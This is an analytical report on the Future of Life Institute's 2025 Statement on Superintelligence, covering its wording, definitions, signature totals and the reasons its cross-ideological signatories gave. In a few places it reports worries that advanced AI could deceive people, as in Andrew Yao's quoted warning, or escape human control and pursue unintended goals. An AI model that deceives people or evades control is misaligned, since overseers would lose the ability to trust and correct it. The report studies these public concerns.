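# The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its cross-ideological signatories

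## What does the Statement say, and where did it come from?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (the Statement) is a one-sentence open letter whose signatories call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that would far surpass every human at nearly every kind of mental work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit based in the United States, released it on 22 October 2025. Hundreds of prominent people had already signed, among them AI scientists, Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of members of the public signed later. The Statement has no legal force and no stated addressee. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) described it as squarely aimed at companies like Google, OpenAI and Meta, though no company's name appears in the text.

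### The sentence, part by part

The Statement is a single sentence of thirty words. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that is not lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition covers development, so a company that built a superintelligence and kept it in its own data centre would violate the prohibition even if it never sold access. The Statement doesn't specify who should enact the prohibition, how anyone would detect a breach, or what the penalty would be. The prohibition has no expiry date and lasts until both conditions hold.

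Stuart Russell, a signatory and Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, said of the Statement, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description fits the Statement's first condition, which concerns safety, but not its second, which requires public support. In most countries a company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But a drug regulator does not ask whether the public wants the drug to exist. Under the Statement, the prohibition would remain even after a perfect demonstration of safety if the public still said no. FLI meant this second condition seriously. On the day of the release, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

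The first condition is also more demanding than it looks, because scientists must agree, before anyone has built superintelligence, that it *will be* done safely. Their consensus would have to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. FLI did not specify how broad the consensus must be, which country's public has to buy in, or who announces that the conditions have been met.

### What counts as superintelligence

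FLI defined superintelligence in the short preamble above the operative sentence, not in the sentence itself, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to the definition that made the word familiar. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Superintelligence is a step beyond artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) explained as AI that matches all human intellectual capabilities.

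FLI's own press release sets a different bar. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (FLI's website now gives the release the date 27 March 2026, but the text is the one from October 2025, down to the announcement that FLI launched the initiative "today".)

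The press release's definition of superintelligence uses "most" where the preamble's uses "essentially all", a difference that could matter a good deal to anyone trying to obey the prohibition. A system that beats every living mathematician, programmer, lawyer and chess player, but negotiates badly and cannot tell when a colleague is upset, may well already be a superintelligence under the press release's definition, which would put its developer in breach, but not under the preamble's. The press release also omits the word "significantly", so a narrow win over the best human would be enough. It also quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio predicting systems that surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. Bengio was describing the most advanced AI in general, not defining superintelligence, but a hurried reader could easily confuse this still lower standard with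 the two definitions.

The preamble can more reasonably be treated as what people signed, since it appeared on the same page as the sentence. According to the preamble, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. AFP reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2025 that superintelligence might arrive within five years.

### The preamble's list of harms

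The preamble begins, "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." The word "tools" matters because FLI distinguishes AI that people use for a particular purpose, which it wants more of, from AI that outdoes people at everything, which it does not want built under present conditions. Hardin makes the same distinction in the press release, asking for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education.

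FLI then lists the concerns. People might become economically useless and lose what power they have. They might also lose their liberty, civil rights, dignity or control over events. National security might suffer, and FLI closes the list with "even potential human extinction". A reader who thinks that talk of extinction is science fiction can find several other worries on the list.

FLI also worded the concerns carefully. It wrote that the companies' goal "has raised concerns", without saying that the concerns are correct, how likely any of the harms are, or that every signatory shares them all. Press coverage tended to omit these distinctions. Storyboard18's *Over 850 global leaders urge ban on 'AI Superintelligence'* (2025), for example, presented the list of concerns as the letter's own warning of devastating consequences. That describes FLI's beliefs fairly, but it is a little stronger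 than what FLI asked people to sign.

### Common knowledge

In the last line of the preamble, FLI wrote that the Statement "aims to create common knowledge" that more and more experts and prominent people oppose rushing to superintelligence. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose a hundred legislators each privately think that companies should not build superintelligence yet, but each assumes the other ninety-nine would laugh at the idea. Nobody wants to speak first, so they all stay silent, and each takes the silence as confirmation. If a pollster writes to each legislator in confidence with the true figures, this helps, but each may still wonder whether the others opened the letter or believed it. A public list of names removes that doubt as well, because everybody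 can see it and knows that others have seen it. This makes speaking up less risky for the next person.

Showing that the public objects to superintelligence could change what politicians are willing to do about the race to build it. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, made a stronger claim when he told The National (2025) that companies keep racing only "because nobody is speaking out against it". This is hard to believe as it stands. Two years earlier, FLI itself had described the AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race", and a company in a race has a reason to continue even if everyone knows the public objects, since its rivals will get ahead if it stops alone.

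The AI commentator Zvi, who signed the Statement, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that common knowledge of the opposition to building superintelligence did not yet exist, and that it was worth creating even without a concrete short-term policy.

### FLI and its earlier letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has long used open letters. *FLI Open Letters* lists appeals going back to 2015 on nuclear weapons, AI research priorities and autonomous weapons. The autonomous weapons letter drew 34,378 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and others. FLI was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, by a group that included Tegmark, an MIT physicist who now does AI research, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. It now has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

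The best known of them before 2025 was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which appeared that March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter's many other requests included new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm.

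FLI had already published early versions of both of the Statement's conditions in 2023. It wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Two and a half years later, FLI kept these two ideas in the Statement and dropped nearly everything else.

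Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed the pause letter. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported, and no laboratory paused.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement). Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also listed executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories,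 and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

FLI clearly had this text in mind in 2025. The Center for AI Safety had introduced its sentence as a "succinct statement" meant to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who take AI's most severe risks seriously. FLI's preamble uses nearly the same wording but ends by describing these people as opposing a rush to superintelligence.

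The effects of the two 2023 texts are hard to establish. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries might agree to a moratorium, describes the texts and then two events from that autumn. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and 28 countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. The texts may have contributed to these events, but governments had other reasons to act in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Zvi thinks the pause letter did damage. He argues that it weakened the extinction statement and that opponents used it for years to mock anyone who raised the dangers of future AI, as though all such people had wanted a pause in 2023.

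### Stronger than one, narrower than the other

Zvi places the Statement between its two predecessors in strength, which seems right. It is stronger than the extinction statement because it calls for a prohibition. An executive can agree that preventing extinction is a global priority and keep building more powerful models, perhaps believing that a careful company had better get there first. Nobody can consistently support the Statement while trying to build superintelligence before its conditions are met.

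The Statement is narrower than the pause letter, which would have immediately stopped the next generation of models. Under the Statement, a company could keep training successors to its current model as long as none of them was a superintelligence. Zvi points out that the Statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they are right, a sensible version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time.

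In two other respects, though, the Statement is more demanding than the pause letter. Its prohibition may last indefinitely, rather than six months. Its threshold is also harder to apply in advance. A laboratory could apply the pause letter's threshold before building a system, since FLI had suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. But a laboratory may learn whether a system outperforms all humans at essentially everything only after building it. Zvi avoids this problem by reading the Statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. That reading is reasonable, but the Statement's wording does not settle whether it is correct.

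A month before the Statement, during the United Nations General Assembly, AI researchers and industry workers urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to AFP. The Center for AI Safety has since gone further than its one-sentence statement of 2023. In October 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of a public campaign called Team Human. Signatories of the campaign's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver their names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

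### How many people signed?

On 22 October 2025 AFP counted more than 700 signatories, and Storyboard18 more than 850. By that evening the page was open to the public, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was advertising over 15,000. Zvi recorded 32,214 within days, more than the pause letter's total of 31,810. The Center for AI Safety gave a figure of more than 50,000 in an undated newsletter, probably from the last days of October. At about the same time, FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported "almost 65,000" in its text, despite its title.

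Later signature counts disagree. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, gives about 68,000 for late 2025. In July 2026 the Statement's own page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition run by the campaign group Ekō. But the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) claimed more than 120,000 just over a month after the Statement's release. A counter on the institute's main website showed 134,015 in both February and August 2026.

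FLI has published two signature totals for the letter, and they differ by 62,625. On the day of the release, a forum user, plex (2025), guessed in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō's signatures went through lighter checks and were then added to the total. Something similar may explain the higher total, but FLI acknowledges only 5,000 Ekō signatures, far too few to account for the difference. The lower total is safer to cite because it appears beside the text that people signed. On either count, the great majority signed in the first weeks. The lower total grew by only about 6,500 between the end of October 2025 and July 2026, and the higher one did not change between February and August.

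## Who signed, who did not, and what reasons did they give?

Most of the people in those totals are ordinary members of the public. FLI built its publicity around a much smaller group and listed ten of them at the top of the Statement's page. According to Zvi, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell came first, followed by the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley.

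FLI's press release included comments from eleven signatories outside its own staff. Of the ten people at the top of the page, only Bengio and Russell were among them. FLI chose which comments to print, and an organisation campaigning for a prohibition has little reason to print lukewarm ones. The comments are therefore good evidence of what those eleven people think, but they don't reliably show why hundreds of other prominent people signed. Interviews, essays and broadcasts give some of the other signatories' reasons.

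### AI scientists and Nobel laureates

Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Journalists often call them "godfathers" of AI.

Bengio does not object to superintelligence as such, and he thinks the advances could help solve major global problems. In the comment that Hardin printed, he says that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must first work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or through malicious use, where a person turns the system against others. He also wants the public to have a much stronger say. These two demands closely match the Statement's two conditions, though "incapable of harming people" is a higher bar than "safely and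 controllably", which most people would say a modern car meets even though it can harm people.

Russell's reason is the risk of extinction. He wrote that superintelligence is a technology that "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". Citing the developers is clever because Russell doesn't have to defend a probability of his own, and anyone who finds the danger absurd has to explain why the people building the technology have taken it seriously. But the argument then depends on the developers' judgement. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, noted that these companies sometimes inflate what their products can do. If they exaggerate the power of their systems, they may be exaggerating the danger too.

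FLI's release has no comment from Hinton, though he has warned about the dangers of AI often enough that his signature surprised nobody.

Several people who work full-time on AI risk also signed, and Zvi collected some of their remarks. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would have written a different statement but signed this one rather than quarrel over small differences. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, argued that it would be insane to develop superintelligence under intense competitive pressure with anything like our present understanding. He also pointed out that a superintelligence, as the preamble defines it, would outthink people at persuasion, hacking and politics as well as at mathematics and coding.

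The Future of Life Institute counted five Nobel laureates among the first signatories: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the anti-nuclear campaigner Beatrice Fihn. None of the five gave a reason in the release. By the end of October, the institute counted eight laureates.

How much these names should count depends on what they are meant to show. Hinton won his physics prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, so his opinion bears directly on whether anyone can control it. Wilczek won his for work on the force that holds quarks together and Mather for measuring the afterglow of the Big Bang, and neither achievement brings special insight into controlling machines. Acemoğlu has studied what automation does to workers. Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Peace Prize in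 2017, though the prize belongs to the campaign rather than to her. Most of these prizes therefore provide little evidence of the "broad scientific consensus" in the first condition. They are more useful for FLI's other purpose, which was to show that respectable people are willing to object in public.

### National security officials and politicians

Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest post in the American military, under both George W. Bush and Obama. Rice was Obama's national security adviser and later directed Joe Biden's Domestic Policy Council. Neither gave a reason in FLI's release. A US Department of Defense biography describes Rice as a senior adviser to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, on what AI means for national security and geopolitics. She therefore likely had a security motive for signing, though this is a guess.

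Two less famous officials gave reasons for signing. One, Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, rejected the idea of a contest between "doomers and optimists" and called the technology a common challenge for humanity. He wrote that it "must not be unleashed" until developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. His comment doesn't quite match the Statement. He wrote about AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, so he seems to want caution sooner. But he objected to unleashing the technology, while the Statement would forbid even developing it.

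Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, made more of a moral appeal than a threat assessment. He told readers to listen when AI researchers warn of extinction and "tech leaders build doomsday bunkers", and he called superintelligence without safeguards perhaps the ultimate human hubris, "power without moral restraint".

Neither man argued that the United States must get to superintelligence before China, the usual national security argument for going faster. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns on the harms of technology, answered that argument in a comment that Zvi reproduced. He wrote that neither country "wins" if it builds something vastly smarter than itself that it demonstrably cannot control. To show that the two governments can cooperate, he cited an understanding between Xi Jinping and Biden to keep AI out of the command and control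 of nuclear weapons, which he said Xi had personally requested. The precedent is encouraging, but that agreement was easy because neither president had much to gain from giving AI control of nuclear weapons, whereas both countries expect large economic and military rewards from more capable AI.

The best-known American names among elected politicians were Crowley and Don Beyer, a Democratic House member from Virginia. The Future of Life Institute later counted seven former members of Congress from both parties, and British and European parliamentarians also signed. Crowley gave no reason in the release. Zvi lists Beyer as a signer, but Beyer's comment is much milder than the Statement and doesn't commit him to supporting a prohibition. Beyer wrote that people won't realise AI's promise without accounting for the risks, and that developers and policymakers must consider the dangers "raised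 by these leading thinkers".

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, said AI could advance human rights, reduce inequality and protect the planet, but that pursuing superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". She asked for a human-centred path that serves dignity and justice.

### Religious leaders

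Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and former engineer who teaches moral philosophy at LUISS University in Rome, has explained his reasons at greater length than almost any other signatory. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he writes that for a Christian, human intelligence is sacred because it includes the capacity to judge right from wrong and to seek what is true and beautiful. He traces this capacity to the soul, the "divine spark", and calls it a grave error to mistake data processing for wisdom. He also argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and that it is morally unacceptable to build systems that people cannot control or to let such systems make too many critical decisions. He therefore supports both of the Statement's conditions, scientific consensus and clear public consent.

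The argument about power doesn't depend on the argument about the soul. FLI defined superintelligence by performance at cognitive tasks, and a machine without a soul might still outperform every human at hacking or military planning. An atheist can accept that such a machine would be dangerous without accepting anything Benanti says about the divine spark. His theology matters more when he writes about dignity and legal status. He holds that only humans have moral and legal agency, so AI systems must never have rights, however capable they become. He also wants machines barred from lethal decisions, and he objects to mass surveillance, to a narrow elite monopolising AI's benefits and to the energy and water data centres use. The Statement includes none of these demands.

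Before the Statement, Benanti said in an Associated Press interview carried by America Magazine that regulating AI should mean keeping it compatible with democracy, not limiting its development. In February 2025, he warned that unregulated AI could lead to bioweapons and wider income inequality, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis' AI adviser, experts raise concerns about artificial intelligence* (2025). Eight months later, he signed the Statement's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions would be consistent if he considers superintelligence a special case and public consent a democratic test.

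Headlines about "the Pope's AI adviser" made Benanti's signature look more official than it was. He told Tews in *How the Vatican is shaping the ethics of artificial intelligence* that he and the Vatican are "two different entities". Pope Leo XIV has since raised similar concerns himself. Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown* reports that the Pope warned in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that humanity "must neither be replaced nor surpassed". Benanti told Decode39 that the Pope was treating computation as a moral question involving freedom, truth and human dignity.

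The two best-known Protestant signatories, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, are American evangelicals. Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. He wants companies to build powerful AI tools quickly, for medicine and other practical uses, but he opposes autonomous machines that outthink people and "nobody knows how to control". He called building them dangerous, immoral and completely unnecessary. Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, warned that a race without "clear and morally informed parameters" would undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering.

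Neither man appealed to scripture or the soul. They seem to disagree about where the prohibition should lead. Kim objects to racing without moral limits, which leaves room for a superintelligence built within those limits. Moore's comment suggests that creating superintelligent machines is immoral in itself, in which case no amount of safety research would make it right.

### Bannon and Beck

Bannon, who was Trump's White House chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the programme *War Room*, gave no reason in FLI's release. Neither did Beck, a talk-radio host and the founder of the conservative outlet The Blaze. *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (Dastin, 2025) reports that neither man immediately replied to a request for comment. Dastin read their signatures as a possible sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right, while people with ties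 to Silicon Valley held influential posts in Trump's administration. That interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether Bannon was worried about extinction, jobs or mainly the power of technology companies.

Beck soon invited Tegmark onto his radio programme and urged listeners to sign. The Blaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025) quotes Beck telling them, "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology". He also objected on religious grounds, saying that Altman believes he is "creating God" and that many people in Silicon Valley want to meet a God of their own making. The friar Benanti's objection to a lifeless new authority is similar.

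### Business, entertainment and the Sussexes

Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, and Branson, who founded the Virgin Group, gave no reasons in the release. The British actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control", and that nobody needs it to get the most out of AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thought superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization" and, like Moore, called it completely unnecessary.

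If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, as Fry says, scientists can never agree that it will be done controllably, so the first condition cannot be met. Fry is in effect arguing for a permanent ban, while Bengio is asking for research that would eventually allow the prohibition to end.

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that he wants AI tools for medicine and national security, but asked whether AI also needs to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising. He added that this is what big technology companies mean by building superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* noted that he had already written a New York Times article against Meta's chatbots. His wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board before Altman briefly lost his job in 2023.

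These are serious complaints, but the Statement wouldn't address them. A chatbot that talks to a child inappropriately is nowhere near superintelligence, so a company could go on selling it under the prohibition. Harrison Dupré raised the same objection to the whole letter in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, pointing out that AI already spreads misinformation, produces non-consensual pornography and worsens mental health crises without being anything like superintelligent.

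The musician will.i.am has used AI enthusiastically in his own work. His signature is consistent with that, because the preamble praises AI tools and the prohibition covers only superintelligence. Later signatories included the singers Grimes and Kate Bush and the actor Natasha Lyonne.

Prince Harry and Meghan drew more headlines than any other signatories. FLI described them as digital safety advocates. Harry wrote that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it" and that the test of progress is how wisely people steer rather than how fast they move. He added, "There is no second chance," which suggests he has an irreversible disaster in mind, though he didn't say what kind. The release included no separate comment from Meghan.

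### Which reasons recur

The reasons that signatories gave in these comments, essays and broadcasts sort roughly as follows. Many people gave more than one.

| Reason | Signatories who gave it |
|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Wolfsthal, Moore, Kim, Fry, Beck, Harris, Benanti |
| Dignity, rights or moral limits | Robinson, Moore, Kim, Beall, Benanti |
| Extinction | Russell, Beall, Beck |
| Superintelligence is unnecessary | Moore, Fry, Harari |
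| Too little say for the public | Bengio, Benanti |
| Malicious use | Bengio, Benanti |
| People replaced or made redundant | Prince Harry, Benanti |
| Corporate or elite power | Gordon-Levitt, Benanti |
| Rivalry between states | Harris |
| Harm to children | Gordon-Levitt |

Loss of control was the reason shared by the widest range of signatories. A former national security official, two evangelicals, a Catholic friar, an actor and a conservative broadcaster all gave it. Bengio's concern about misalignment arguably belongs with theirs, since a misaligned system is one its makers have failed to control.

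Signatories cited extinction less often, and more cautiously, than FLI's reputation might suggest. Russell attributed the claim that there is a risk to the developers, and Beall attributed it to AI researchers. Beck and some signatories who write about AI risk for a living spoke of the end of humanity without attributing the claim to others. Zvi thinks building superintelligence under present conditions would probably kill everyone.

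None of the eleven comments in the release mentions employment or wages, although FLI put "human economic obsolescence" first in the preamble's list of concerns. Prince Harry's worry about AI replacing humanity comes closest, but it could as easily refer to human purpose as to human work. The signatories may still have thought jobs important, since eleven comments are a small sample and FLI selected them, perhaps with other reasons in mind. But the famous signatories' comments don't justify describing the Statement as a protest about unemployment.

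Some signatories also used language more typical of another group. Beall, the former defence official, wrote about hubris and moral restraint, while Moore, the pastor, wrote about curing diseases and solving practical problems. Only Harris, who is neither a diplomat nor a soldier, made an argument about the rivalry between the United States and China.

Moore, Gordon-Levitt, Harari, Kim, Fry and Robinson also praised what AI can do for people, before or after objecting to superintelligence. Some of the wording is very similar. Moore and Gordon-Levitt both wanted AI tools that help cure diseases, Moore and Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Harari's phrase "controllable AI tools" also appears in Hardin's text. FLI may have suggested lines to the people it approached, or the signatories may have picked up the language of the preamble. Either way, the eleven people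 did not arrive at the same thought independently, so the agreement among their comments is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The claim that superintelligence is unnecessary also needs more support than anyone gave it. A prohibition would do little harm if narrower tools can deliver the cures, but if some cures require a system that outthinks every human scientist, people would die without them. Moore, Fry and Harari didn't say why they were confident that a prohibition would cause no such deaths.

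### How FLI assembled the list

FLI had an earlier appeal to build on. On 12 September 2025, less than six weeks before the Statement, a group of scholars and technology figures meeting in Rome published *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), addressed to Pope Leo XIV and all global leaders. Benanti coordinated the scientific work. The eighteen drafters also included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Harari, will.i.am and Tegmark, who were all associated with the Statement in October.

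One passage of the Rome appeal reads like an early draft of the Statement. The drafters opposed developing superintelligent AI without both "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and the public's clear consent. FLI replaced "can be done" with "will be done", which is more demanding because scientists might agree that a safe superintelligence is possible but doubt that a particular company would build one. FLI also cut nearly everything else, including calls for a binding international treaty, an oversight body with enforcement powers, a ban on life-or-death decisions by AI, a refusal of legal personhood for machines and limits on environmental damage. TIME reported that the Statement's organisers kept the text minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories.

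Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that Bengio and Russell joined two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. All four later signed the Statement.

FLI had also been courting religious groups. At an October forum, apparently in 2024, Tegmark said the Catholic Church should advocate a pause on AGI and superintelligence. In an account carried by the Diocese of Scranton, he based his argument on human cloning, saying that it could have made a great deal of money, but the Church opposed it and it is now illegal everywhere.

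He used the same example on Beck's programme in 2025, this time to argue that a technology can be possible and still never be built, because people everywhere come to see it as shameful. In The Blaze's account, he chose other arguments to suit a conservative audience. He said that exempting AI companies from the safety standards every other industry meets would be "corporate welfare". He called the contest with China a "suicide race" and argued that neither government would want to build something that takes power from both. To show what happens without regulation, he described thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects and led governments to regulate medicines more strictly.

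The comparison with human cloning makes FLI's chances look better than they are, because no large industry had grown up around cloning when churches and governments turned against it. Several of the world's richest companies are already competing to build superintelligence, and they have far more to lose from a taboo than a few fertility clinics did.

O'Brien interpreted the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, even as Trump's White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Tegmark's stated aim supports this interpretation. He told O'Brien that he hoped to stigmatize the race so much that "the U.S. government just steps in". Trump led that government in October 2025, and a list of only Democrats and professors would have had little influence over it.

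Tegmark also thought the critics had changed. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," he said. His colleague Aguirre argued to TIME that the campaign would grow because people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to state them. FLI was also in a hurry because its organisers thought superintelligence could arrive in as little as one or two years.

Transformer, which reported the launch and published Benanti's essay, disclosed that FLI donates to its publisher, so the coverage of this recruitment was not entirely independent of FLI.

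### Signatories from China and elsewhere

Yao and Zhang are the best-known signatories from outside the West. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* identified Yao as a Turing Award winner and professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang as a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now directs Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research. FLI's release has no comment from either.

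Yao has given his reasons elsewhere. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as warning that once large models become intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and he has called for attention to existential risks from AI. MIRI also describes a speech to the UN Security Council in which Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that humans had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. Yao is therefore not alone in his concern among senior Chinese scientists. But these scientists do not speak for the Chinese government, and their warnings are not evidence that Beijing would accept a prohibition.

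It is unclear how many other signatories came from China. The Future of Life Institute gave no breakdown by country in its October newsletter. It listed a Peng Zhang among the "AI company executives" who had signed, but did not name his company. O'Brien called the list politically and geographically diverse, but the claim of political diversity is easier to defend. Apart from Yao, Zhang and Harari, who is Israeli, nearly all the signatories whom reporters singled out live in North America or Europe. FLI may have many supporters in India, Brazil or Nigeria, but it did not feature them prominently in the campaign.

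### The missing names and one OpenAI employee

Harrison Dupré listed five notable people who had not signed: Altman; Amodei of Anthropic; Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division; Elon Musk, the founder of xAI; and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Tegmark told O'Brien he had written to the heads of all the major American developers but hadn't expected them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they felt an irresistible pressure to keep going and not let a rival overtake them.

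Some of these absences are more informative than others. Sacks's failure to sign revealed nothing new about his views, because he was never a plausible signatory. The week before, he had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the risks of AI. Transformer noted that another White House official, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI.

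Altman and Amodei did not sign, although both had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Executives could sign that statement and keep building AI, whereas the 2025 Statement called for prohibiting the main project of Altman's company, which he describes as a "superintelligence research company". Harrison Dupré found Altman's silence striking because he had signed the earlier statement, but this difference makes it less striking.

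Musk had signed the pause letter, which made stronger demands on developers than the extinction statement did. But O'Brien points out that he was quietly founding an AI company at the time to compete with those he wanted to pause. His earlier signature is therefore poor evidence that he would have accepted a limit on his own work. By 2025 his company, xAI, was among those the Statement would bind.

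FLI displayed comments by Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Sacks and Musk, none of whom had signed, alongside those of signatories on the Statement's website. Gizmodo considered the choice pointed and recalled a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Quoting non-signatories is fair if the page makes their position clear, and it supports Russell's argument that the warnings come from the developers themselves. But the campaign relies on the names of its supporters, and a hurried visitor might mistake Altman for one of them.

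One OpenAI employee had signed by the day of the release. TIME identified him as Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff, but did not quote him or report his reasons. Within about a week, the Future of Life Institute said in its newsletter that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed, but it did not name them.

One signature from a large company is hard to interpret. Employees may stay silent because they disagree with the Statement, or because they agree but do not want to say so publicly while working there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembers colleagues worrying about public opinion. In a comment that Zvi reproduced, he recalled hearing that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let OpenAI build it.

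## How could people who agree on so little sign the same sentence?

Johnnie Moore and Yoshua Bengio both signed the same thirty-word statement, although Moore thinks that creating superintelligent machines is immoral and Bengio wants scientists to work out how to create them safely. If Bengio's research succeeds, Moore will presumably oppose the result.

An agreement like this one has five plausible explanations. The signatories may share one reason, a fear of losing control of the machines. They may have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. They may have a common opponent in the large technology companies. FLI may have written a sentence so vague and so easy to sign that agreeing to it meant little. Or FLI may have asked people who were likely to say yes. Several of these could be true at once, and the explanation for Bannon may differ from the one for Benanti.

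### Fear of losing control

The widest range of signatories gave loss of control as their reason, and the Statement's first condition requires that superintelligence be built "controllably". But people use "control" to mean two different things. Jon Wolfsthal, the former Obama official, wants to be sure that the technology cannot escape from humans. Others worry more about which humans would be in charge. In September 2026, Bannon told an FLI gathering in Washington that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

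If OpenAI built a superintelligence that did exactly what Sam Altman told it to do, Wolfsthal's stated worry would largely disappear. Bannon's would grow, because one of the oligarchs he worries about would control it.

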